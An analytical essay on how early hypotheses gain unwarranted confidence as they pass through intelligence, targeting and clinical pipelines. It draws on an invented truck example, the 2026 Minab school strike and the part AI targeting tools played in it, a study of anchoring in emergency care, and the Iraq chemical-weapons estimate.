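# How confirmation cascades in intelligence pipelines bias AI-assisted judgments toward acting

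## The chain from first report to decision

In a confirmation cascade, confidence in an early hypothesis grows beyond what the evidence warrants as the hypothesis passes through successive stages of analysis. The first report includes a tentative explanation. Colleagues at later stages adopt it, and by the time it reaches the decision-maker, everyone treats it as settled, although little new evidence has come in. The pattern appears in accounts of mistaken air strikes, wrongful convictions and wrong diagnoses. Software now does part of the work at almost every stage, in recent years including large language models.

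A pipeline is the ordered series of human and automated stages between the first report and the decision. A handover is the point where one stage passes its product to the next. The working hypothesis is the explanation that people in the pipeline currently treat as true.

### From a sensor to a strike

Military targeting is a good first example because the United States publishes its doctrine, the official guidance on how its forces should work. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several countries' doctrines into four phases, which they note overlap and loop back in practice. A finer division is more useful for following a hypothesis through the process: collection, detection, analysis, nomination, validation, approval, strike and assessment.

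Collection brings in satellite and drone images, radar tracks, intercepted calls and reports from people on the ground. Detection picks out something of interest, such as a truck parked where there was none the day before. Analysis determines what the object is and what it does, and is the first stage that requires serious inference. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which a sensor can detect, from its functional ones, which analysts mostly cannot observe directly and may need "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning" to work out. For example, a camera can show a building, but an analyst has to infer that it is a headquarters.

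Nomination happens twice under *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint doctrine for the American services. Someone first nominates an object for development, and staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. Much later, once the object is on a list of validated targets, part of the force nominates it for attack within a set period. So "nominated" can mean either that an analyst thinks a building is worth a closer look or that aircraft might hit it this week.

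Two checks lie between those nominations. In vetting, the intelligence agencies review whether the analysts have characterised the target correctly. *JP 3-60* makes this optional and reserves it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. Their answer does not bind the commander. In validation, a board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A board can do this conscientiously and still accept the identification in the folder. The U.S. Air Force text requires validation to continue until forces strike the target or drop it. This should catch a building whose use has changed, provided someone looks at it again.

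Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list protects a place only if the place is on it and everyone has the same copy. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how planners of air operations keep their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, which come to differ between commands. A planner with an old copy can send aircraft to a place that a colleague has moved to the no-strike list.

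The commander then approves a prioritised list, planners match weapons and aircraft to it, and crews carry out the strikes. In the standard air cycle this takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, and the list locks 36 hours before the flying day begins. Targets found too late for the list go through a faster process called dynamic targeting. The same general standards apply, but *JP 3-60* accepts that analysts may know the target in less detail. After a strike, assessors typically ask whether it had the desired effect and what to do next, and their findings feed the next list. Checking whether the original identification was right is a separate task, and the strike may have destroyed the evidence needed for it.

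### The same chain in a hospital

A hospital handles a patient in much the same way. A triage nurse records the complaint in a few words and assigns a level of urgency. An emergency physician takes a history, orders tests and forms a working diagnosis, often before all the results are back. That diagnosis is already on the admission note when the ward team receives and treats the patient.

| Targeting stage | What passes to the next stage | Nearest step in a hospital |
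|---|---|---|
| Collection | Images, intercepts, reports | The patient's account, vital signs |
| Detection | A flagged object or event | The triage note |
| Analysis | A judgment of what the object is | The emergency physician's working diagnosis |
| Nomination | A folder and a place on a list | Referral to a specialty |
| Validation | A target cleared under law and guidance | The ward team's review |
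| Approval | A prioritised list and orders | The senior doctor's plan, the patient's consent |
| Strike | A mission report | A drug or an operation |
| Assessment | A report on effects | Follow-up |

The comparison with a hospital has limits. Any doctor on the ward can question the patient again, while an officer at the approval stage usually has only a folder and perhaps a video feed. People also come to hospital because something is wrong with them, so sending one home has its own dangers, whereas most trucks in a war zone pose no threat.

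### Where the AI tools sit

Most of the software in these pipelines consists of decision-support systems, which gather, rank or interpret information for a person who decides. An AI advisor is a decision-support system that gives assessments or recommendations, and the operator is the person who uses it and decides, or recommends, whether to act. Blanchard and Bruun contrast such systems with autonomous weapons, which can attack a misidentified target with no further human input. A misidentification by a decision-support system leads to harm only if people act on it.

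Image detectors work near the start of the chain. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone imagery. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, picks out vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to GovConWire. It is also the best-known data-fusion platform, combining sensor feeds, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces into one picture that many users share. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in an Army corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon officials who say it has over 100,000 users, twice the number in January, and credit it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day) of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

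A shared picture solves the problem of the outdated spreadsheet because corrections reach everyone at once, but so do wrong labels. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may check less for themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the platform has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. This may leave fewer places where someone could notice a discrepancy.

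Translators, summarisers and scoring tools work in the middle of the chain. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the research groups Airwars and AI Now, shows how they might combine in a fictional strike. An analyst who cannot read the local dialect has to trust a machine translation containing the words "launching soon". Another program scores the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, which just meets the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the supporting evidence, skips some of it and confirms. The story is not evidence of how often this happens, though its makers say advanced militaries already use each of the tools in it.

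Language models that answer an operator's questions are the newest AI tools in the chain. Maven first ran on Anthropic's Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved that work to other companies' models, and its users had ChatGPT and Grok. One official told Vincent that they refused to see any product that staff had not run through AI at least once. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that such models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. AI is also used to verify intelligence, and US Central Command expanded this use after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Hospitals have counterparts to most of these tools, in software that marks suspicious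 areas on scans, warns of sepsis or drafts the notes that the next doctor reads.

### One truck, three stages

An invented case shows how ordinary errors of judgment build on one another. A drone films a truck with a long tube on its bed outside a barn. In this district, one such truck in ten carries a rocket launcher, and the other nine carry irrigation pipe. An image detector flags 80 percent of the launcher trucks and wrongly flags 20 percent of the pipe trucks. It flags this one. A launcher truck is four times as likely to be flagged as a pipe truck, and this ratio is called the flag's likelihood ratio. The flag raises the probability that the truck carries a launcher from 10 percent to 31 percent. The first analyst writes "possible launcher", which is a fair description.

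A second analyst receives that label with more footage. Men carry long objects from the barn to the truck, which farmers and rocket crews would do equally often. The truck then drives to a field with sprinklers in it, which is evidence against a launcher. The analyst should lower the estimate but barely does, because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first estimate or label one was given. The analyst also interprets the loading as resupply. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. The analyst then reports "probable launcher, resupply observed".

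At the third stage, the operator asks a language model what supports the assessment. The model lists the detector's flag, the first analyst's label and the resupply, and rates a launcher as likely. All three items are in the record, but the label was based on the flag, and neutral footage was read as a resupply because of the label. An operator who treats them as three separate signals, each as strong as the flag, arrives at an 88 percent probability of a launcher, when the evidence supports a figure below 31 percent. The operator can open the footage of the sprinklers with one click. Accepting the model's answer without doing so is automation bias, which means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led one to reject it.

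The confirmation cascade is the whole rise from 31 to 88. No single step in it was outrageous, and the detector worked as its makers promised.

### Older names for parts of it

Several fields have names for parts of this process. Clinicians call it diagnostic momentum when a tentative diagnosis is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next. In intelligence work, layering means building a new assessment on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainty forward. Circular reporting occurs when one source reaches analysts by several routes and they mistake it for several sources. The term "confirmation cascade" covers all of these, along with two terms from forensic science.

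The terms "bias cascade" and "bias snowball" come from the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, a 2017 letter by Dror, Morgan and colleagues, defines a bias cascade as irrelevant information passing from one stage of an investigation to a later one. In some places, for instance, the person who collects evidence at the crime scene also examines it in the laboratory, already knowing what they heard at the scene. In a bias snowball, the bias grows from stage to stage because findings influence each other. If an examiner of a bite mark knows that DNA from the wound matched the suspect, the match can influence how they interpret the bite. If it does, the jury hears the DNA evidence twice, directly and through its effect on the bite-mark testimony.

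*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) distinguishes a bias cascade from a bias snowball. Suppose a bias X enters at stage A. In a cascade, the same X goes on to affect stages B, C and D. In a snowball, each stage adds to the bias, so B receives X plus A's addition, and C receives X plus the additions from A and B. In the truck case, the bias would have been a cascade if only the label had reached the operator, but the invented resupply made it a snowball.

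Dror contrasts this with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every safeguard has holes but a disaster happens only when the holes in all of them line up. The holes seldom line up when the safeguards are independent, but they do when the people at each stage brief one another. A second examiner who knows the first one's result is therefore a weak check. In April 2024, an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling a jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the verifier had known them beforehand.

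Two cautions apply to extending this argument to targeting or medicine. Dror notes that researchers have mostly studied bias at single stages and seldom followed it through a whole system, so the claim that bias grows from stage to stage rests more on argument than on measurement. Dror's examples also mainly involve information that the examiner did not need, such as a suspect's criminal record. But a ward doctor needs the emergency physician's diagnosis, and a target analyst needs the earlier identification, so withholding either would remove a good deal of useful knowledge along with the bias.

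In what economists call an "information cascade," people decide one after another, and each may copy the earlier choices they see while still reasoning correctly from the information they have. A confirmation cascade, by contrast, involves a mistake at some point, because confidence ends up higher than the evidence supports.

### Toward acting, or toward waiting

A cascade strengthens whichever hypothesis comes first, whether or not it calls for action. A triage note of "anxiety" can lead to a discharge just as "possible launcher" can lead to a strike. A lean toward acting would have to come from how people build and run the pipeline. In targeting, an obvious candidate is that only suspicious trucks get a folder. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many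 potential targets as possible. His remark concerns the systems' purpose and doesn't establish how many of the targets are wrong.

By contrast, the formal checks favor waiting, because most of them can only take targets off the list. Suppose three reviewers must all agree before a strike, and each wrongly passes 20 percent of false targets and wrongly rejects 10 percent of real ones. If they judge independently, fewer than 1 percent of false targets are approved, and 27 percent of real ones are rejected. If the second and third reviewers simply repeat the first one's verdict, only 10 percent of real targets are rejected, but 20 percent of false ones are approved. That is 25 times as many false targets as before, even though the reviewers are just as skilled.

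Such a chain errs toward acting if the people in it wrongly act more often than they wrongly wait, judged by a proper weighing of the evidence. Counting known disasters cannot show whether, or under what conditions, this happens, because a mistaken strike leaves damage and sometimes leads to an inquiry, while a failure to strike a real launcher is seldom reported.

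## How an early label stays in the record: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. The US target database listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The entry may well have been right when it was first written, but it was out of date by 2016, by which time a fence separated the school from the base, and nobody changed it for the next ten years. This differs from the invented case of the truck, in which later analysts gave too much weight to a label that was a guess from the start.

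### The strike and the dead

The provincial governor said the missiles struck at about 10:45 local time, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images with signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, one of them at the school. That pattern fits an attack on a whole compound better than a single stray missile. Footage shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval facility next door, and Just Security notes that no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate Tomahawks.

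Counts of the dead differ. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* has the best-documented count. The group spent months checking public sources and identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the Trump administration, reports in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) that the Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, including an unborn child. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives a United Nations fact-finding mission's toll as "at least 156", while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives it as 157.

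Earlier figures were higher. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175 in March. Sources have used the number 168 in two ways. In OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) it covers pupils and staff together, while Iranian state media used it for children alone and added 14 adults. At some point, someone seems to have applied the number to a different group of people.

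The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. A general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, then took over the investigation, and members of Congress say he submitted a report in April. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections of 3 November. It was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes covered it. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World.

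The evidence is uneven in quality. Anyone can check the fence, the school's website and the names of the dead, but almost everything known about what happened inside the pipeline comes from anonymous officials. Some of them may have had reasons to blame a machine, another agency or a superior.

### The history of the entry

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that a playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the strike. The first public suggestion that the Americans had used old information came from images like these. On 4 March, a week before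 the first leaks from the inquiry, Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) carried an NPR analysis based on commercial photographs rather than anonymous officials.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note went into a digital tool with no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several times but never updated the entry. CNN and Bloomberg have also reported that someone in the intelligence services spotted the change and that it never reached the database, though they and the Los Angeles Times may have spoken to the same people. If the reports are right, somebody in the US government knew about the school for seven years before the strike, but the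 analyst's note was never passed on to the people who prepared targets.

When the war began, CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from data held by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service. Those data still placed the school inside the base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*.

The age of the pictures the Americans relied on may not fully explain the strike, though it is the usual explanation. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. The fence had been standing for roughly three years by then. If the figure is correct, the pictures should have shown that the school was separate from the base. Either nobody checked them for that separation, or somebody looked at them and still identified the site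 as a base.

The former military leaders interviewed by Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained how a fixed site like this is normally chosen and reviewed. It is a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance from a list that CENTCOM has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check again that the targets are legitimate. The former leaders were describing standard practice, and most of them may not have seen the Minab file.

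On that account, one old judgment became a database entry, then a target on a list, then a set of coordinates and finally an approved strike. Each step brought it closer to action, but nothing in the reporting suggests that any step added evidence that the building was military. This makes Minab an unusual confirmation cascade, because nobody needed to become more certain that the school was part of a base. People did not lower their confidence enough as the evidence for the label weakened each year.

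### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had then approved strikes that included the one on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the mistake. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and indicated that the intelligence needed fresh verification, but analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

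Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If the CNN sources are right, the warnings gave them a reason, though perhaps a vague one, since Cohen describes the warnings as concerning Iranian targets in general. A warning that many entries are old is much easier to dismiss than one that a particular building now has its own gate and a playground.

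An official who defended the Pentagon's handling of the case to Cohen agreed that the failures "went back years" and involved several layers of possible missteps. The rush in February can therefore explain only the decision to use the bad entry unchecked, not the entry itself.

### Why nothing corrected the entry

Peacetime use doesn't expose errors in a target entry the way a customer's request exposes errors in a shop's stock list. Nobody acts on the entry, so nobody suffers if it is wrong, and the analyst who opens it has dozens of others to get through. Nothing depended on the Minab entry until the morning of the strike.

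The later checks could not make up for this, because most of them started from the entry. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. As long as the records listed it as a naval base, neither the legal review nor the no-strike list would protect it. According to the same experts, a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would commonly ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, so someone had to suspect a change before the software was used to look for one. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab.

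Repeated review can make a stale entry look more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the military buildings in a database pass into civilian use each year. After ten years, 18 percent of the old entries are wrong. If a reviewer with fresh images, who would notice a change half the time, finds none, the chance that the entry is wrong falls to 10 percent. If a second such reviewer, working independently, also finds none, it falls to 5 percent. But if the reviewers only reread the existing file, the chance stays at 18 percent however many of them sign it. In both cases, the record shows a series of reviews that found nothing wrong.

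Outdated entries in a target database also bias decisions toward acting. Each entry is there because someone judged the site to be military, so an entry that becomes wrong over time marks a civilian building for attack. An old database will also lack bases the enemy has built since, which leads to waiting. However, planners who need many targets quickly will work from the entries they have, and the errors in those entries favor acting.

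After a strike, the military has one more chance to correct its records. It assesses the damage in three phases, and in this case it finished the first two within a week, Cohen reports. Those phases cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, so a missile that lands exactly on a mislabelled school can pass that test. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence on the strike. As of early July nobody had ordered that phase, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They also said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, which could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes.

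The sources and the Pentagon disagree about the reason. One source described leaders "in damage control". In 2025 a third-phase DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third phase, because the reviewers should have no ties to any agency involved in the strike. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the DIA out of deciding who was at fault, but it doesn't justify failing to apply the lessons of this entry to the agency's other old entries on Iran.

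### What part the AI played

People suspected almost immediately that AI was involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that when reporters asked whether it had a role, Hegseth's office referred them to CENTCOM, which declined to comment. According to Futurism, officials told the New York Times that bombing the school was "human error" regardless of how the target was chosen. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Just Security wrote that the preliminary inquiry was considering human failure, an AI-assisted targeting system or both, although officials thought AI was an unlikely cause.

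By September the emphasis had shifted. According to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the full inquiry gave Bloomberg several causes, including outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished document itself cites overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported, according to EconoTimes, that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target.

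The two sets of claims are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest, because software could have created the error, passed it along or left people less time to catch it.

Project Maven almost certainly did not create the error. Someone added the compound to the database well over ten years ago, The New Arab reports, and the fence was up by 2016, both before Project Maven began. None of the officials quoted in these accounts claims that a program falsely detected the naval base or misclassified a photograph of the school. The people who spoke of human error in March were right about the origin of the label.

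It is plausible that AI passed the label along, but the evidence is thin. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. If Minab was among them, the platform made an old entry look like a new recommendation. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets by itself, which could also be true, since a program can put a site near the top of a list and leave the choice to an officer. The retired general David Petraeus thinks a human made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. He is probably right, but that does not establish how much the human knew beyond what was on the screen.

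On the other side, Albergotti writes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab site was fixed and long known. His sources were describing typical use, three weeks after the strike and before the inquiry had reported. The claim about Maven's recommendation is later and more specific, but it comes from officials Bloomberg did not name. Even if true, it does not show that the AI changed the outcome, because the site was probably already on CENTCOM's list and a planner could have picked it from a printed copy.

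The case that AI left less time for checking is stronger in general than it is for Minab. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Former officials told him that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Commanders can use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. AI made the faster pace possible, but according to the CNN sources, commanders chose to use the time to strike more targets.

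Yet the entry had also survived several reviews in earlier years, when there was no war and no pressure to process targets quickly. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to get a new image or search for the address. The published accounts do not give how long anyone spent on the Minab file. Until the Pentagon releases its report, the most defensible reading is that people created the error and left it in place, software probably carried it forward, and the speed of the campaign removed a last chance to catch it, though that chance may have been poor.

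### What an age stamp or a public map could have caught

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that AI targeting platforms can flag the age of their data and prompt planners to bring in newer images. If the system did run on outdated data, the institute argues, the people who configured it are at fault, and the error was preventable. The CNN account suggests instead that the alerts existed and the commanders went ahead anyway.

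An age stamp marks an entry as possibly wrong, but doesn't identify which of many old entries are wrong. In the invented database above, 183 of every 1,000 ten-year-old entries have passed into civilian use, but all 1,000 carry the same warning, so somebody has to look at each place again. If each check takes half an hour, which is a guess, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. At that rate, a military with thousands of people working on such lists could probably have checked the first day's targets, provided that its leaders were willing to begin early or strike fewer places.

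The useful date for the stamp is that of the newest evidence that the building is military. The Minab site had gone through several reviews, so the date of the last review could have made the entry look reasonably fresh.

A search of public sources would have worked better than an age stamp in this case, because a search can turn up a specific reason to doubt a particular building's entry. The school had a vivid website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard. Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. The UN mission judged the school "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database worse than "mere negligence", Crust News reports, though the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

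The method would miss places that leave little trace online, such as a small clinic or a storehouse that a family has moved into. Suppose that public listings show 70 percent of the changed buildings in the invented database as civilian, along with 1 percent of the military ones, by mistake or as a disguise. A search would then flag 128 of the 183 wrong entries and 8 of the 817 correct ones. The other 55 civilian buildings would stay on the list, and they might now seem safer to strike because they had passed a check. An enemy who learned of the method could start listing barracks as schools, so a match is better treated as a reason to take new pictures than as proof that a building is civilian.

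CENTCOM has since moved in this direction. Working with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to the platform, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use, and planners draw on more public information. The platform still cannot correct old entries in the military's authoritative databases. A good argument for that limit is that a program able to rewrite those records could also add its own mistakes to them for every later user. But a person must then transfer each correction from Maven to the database, and in 2019 nobody did that with the analyst's note.

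## How doubt is lost when work is handed on

The analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the people who prepared targets. Doubt can also disappear in smaller ways, when a label loses the word "possible" on its way to the next stage.

### From "possibly" to "is"

The truck outside the barn shows how doubt can be lost without anyone being dishonest. The first analyst thinks there is a 31 percent chance of a launcher, but has to brief the next shift on the truck along with forty other objects, and so shortens everything. A hedge like "possibly" is easier to cut than a noun because the sentence still makes sense without it.

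Suppose the report then goes into a form with a field for the type of object but none for confidence. The analyst can enter "launcher" or "unknown", neither of which is what they believe. Entering "unknown" discards the detector's flag, so a conscientious analyst will probably choose "launcher".

The second analyst sees the entry but not the evidence behind it. The word "launcher" looks the same whether it came from a sharp photograph of a rocket on its rail or from a program that mistakes one pipe truck in five for a launcher. The first analyst has gone off shift, and finding and watching the footage takes 20 minutes. If the second analyst accepts the entry and it is wrong, a colleague has at least made the same mistake, whereas rechecking an entry that turns out to be right puts the analyst 20 minutes behind. Accepting routine entries is a sensible habit, but this entry looks routine even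 though it started as a guess.

By the third stage, the record contains a launcher. At no point did anyone find a reason to stop doubting it.

### What a triage note does to a doctor

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who catalogued the thinking errors behind wrong diagnoses, called this "diagnosis momentum". Clinicians also call it "diagnostic momentum". Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* gives his definition, in which labels get "stickier and stickier" as patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians pass them along, until a possibility becomes definite.

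Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, measured one link of such a chain using records of 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 at 104 facilities of Veterans Affairs, the US health system for veterans. Every patient already had a diagnosis of congestive heart failure and had come in short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill.

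Before the physician sees the patient, a triage nurse enters a short reason for the visit. In 4.1 percent of these visits, the reason mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF", rather than only something like "shortness of breath". All the patients had heart failure in their records, so the mention added little to what was in the chart. The researchers compared what physicians did when the reason mentioned heart failure and when it did not. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for age, sex, heart rate, oxygen level, earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery and the severity of the heart failure.

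| Adjusted result | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes until that test, if done | 90.4 | 74.9 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
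| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Testing for clots fell by about a third, while testing for the disease in the note went up. The last row is what makes this look like a bias. If the note had carried real information that a clot was unlikely, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have one. (The researchers assume that a clot found within 30 days was already there at the visit.)

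The drop in testing is much better supported than the clot results, because it rests on hundreds of tests. Only about 4,400 visits had the label. By the unadjusted rates, physicians found a clot in the emergency department in about two of them, compared with about 11 expected at the other patients' rate. A few cases either way would noticeably change that result. The interval for the 30-day result also allows for anything from a fifth fewer clots among the labelled patients to a third more. So some of the drop in testing might have been justified, though probably not all of it.

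The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned the notes at random. The labelled patients had worse heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots. The researchers could adjust only for what the records contained, which did not include coughing up blood, swollen legs or a nurse's memory that this patient's heart failure often flares up. The patient may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that heart failure was to blame, and the doctor may have followed the patient rather than the note. That would still be momentum by Croskerry's definition, which includes patients among the people who pass a diagnosis on, but rewording the note would not prevent it. The patients were 72 years old on average and almost all men. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they think anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

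The word "anchoring" is also in dispute. Replying to two critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier studies had used numbers as anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful. This matters because an anchor can work even when it is irrelevant. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes how even random numbers shift people's estimates. Heart failure, by contrast, is relevant to a breathless patient, so a physician who considers it has not yet made a mistake. The charge of bias therefore depends on the similar clot rates, which are imprecise.

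There is less evidence for diagnostic momentum as a whole than the term's popularity suggests. Ly and colleagues followed a single handover, and the note contained no hedge, such as "possibly", that could have been dropped. *Diversion and Deviation*, a simulation study published in June 2026, reports as one of its themes that "momentum clouds reasoning", but its participants watched recorded consultations and did not hand patients over to one another. Medical research has shown fairly well that a few letters of text from an earlier stage are associated with a change in what the next person looks for.

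### How a tanker truck became 500 tons

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes a chain of several handoffs, all in writing. In October 2002, five months before the invasion, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The committee's staff spent a year comparing the estimate with the reports it was based on. They found layering in several places, including the section on chemical weapons.

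That chain began in the spring of 2002 with reports of a tanker truck at an ammunition store in the al Musayyib barracks. Analysts identified it as a decontamination vehicle of a type that Iraq's chemical weapons programme had used before the 1991 Gulf War, and they treated it as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Because cargo trucks came and went at the same barracks, they judged that Iraq might be moving chemical munitions. They reasoned that if Iraq was moving them, it must have made the agent to fill them, so the estimate assessed that Iraq "has begun renewed production" of mustard agent and three nerve agents. The agencies then inferred from this production that Iraq must have more in store, and raised their ceiling for the stockpile from 100 tons to 500, "much of it added in the last year".

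The agencies had no reports of a growing stockpile. They had seven reports of renewed production, but analysts did not consider them highly reliable and told the staff that the judgment rested largely on the activity at the barracks. The truck was ambiguous evidence. A State Department analyst told the staff that such vehicles also serve as water trucks for fire safety, which an ordinary ammunition store needs too. As late as September 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons, though it thought some production likely.

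Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 60 percent chance that the truck signals chemical activity. If it does, there is a 70 percent chance that munitions are being moved, and if they are, a 70 percent chance that Iraq made them recently. The chance that all three are true is only about 29 percent, but an analyst at the last step who takes the first two judgments as facts will report 70 percent, hiding the doubt in the earlier steps. The real analysts had other grounds for suspicion, above all Iraq's failure to account for its old stocks, so 29 percent is not an estimate of what they should have believed.

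The Senate committee called building on earlier judgments "a legitimate and often useful analytic tool", but objected that the estimate left out the uncertainty that had accumulated from one judgment to the next.

The wording also became more certain. In 2000 the agencies had written "We believe that Iraq has chemical agent". The key judgments of 2002, the summary at the front that busy readers rely on, stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The officer responsible for the chemical section told the staff that he had meant the statement to sum up the main text. Several analysts said afterwards that "We judge that Baghdad has chemical weapons" would have been closer to their views. Later in the estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they had little specific information about the stockpile, and a footnote explained how they had arrived at 500 tons, but the key judgments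 did not point readers to these explanations.

A doubt can be dropped because it seems too minor to justify reopening a question. The draft claimed that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. At the meeting where the agencies agreed on the text, the Defense Intelligence Agency proposed deleting "primarily" because it could not tell how much of the industry served weapons. The word stayed, and the agency did not think the disagreement important enough for a footnote. A CIA analyst later told the staff that "we don't think it was 'primarily.'"

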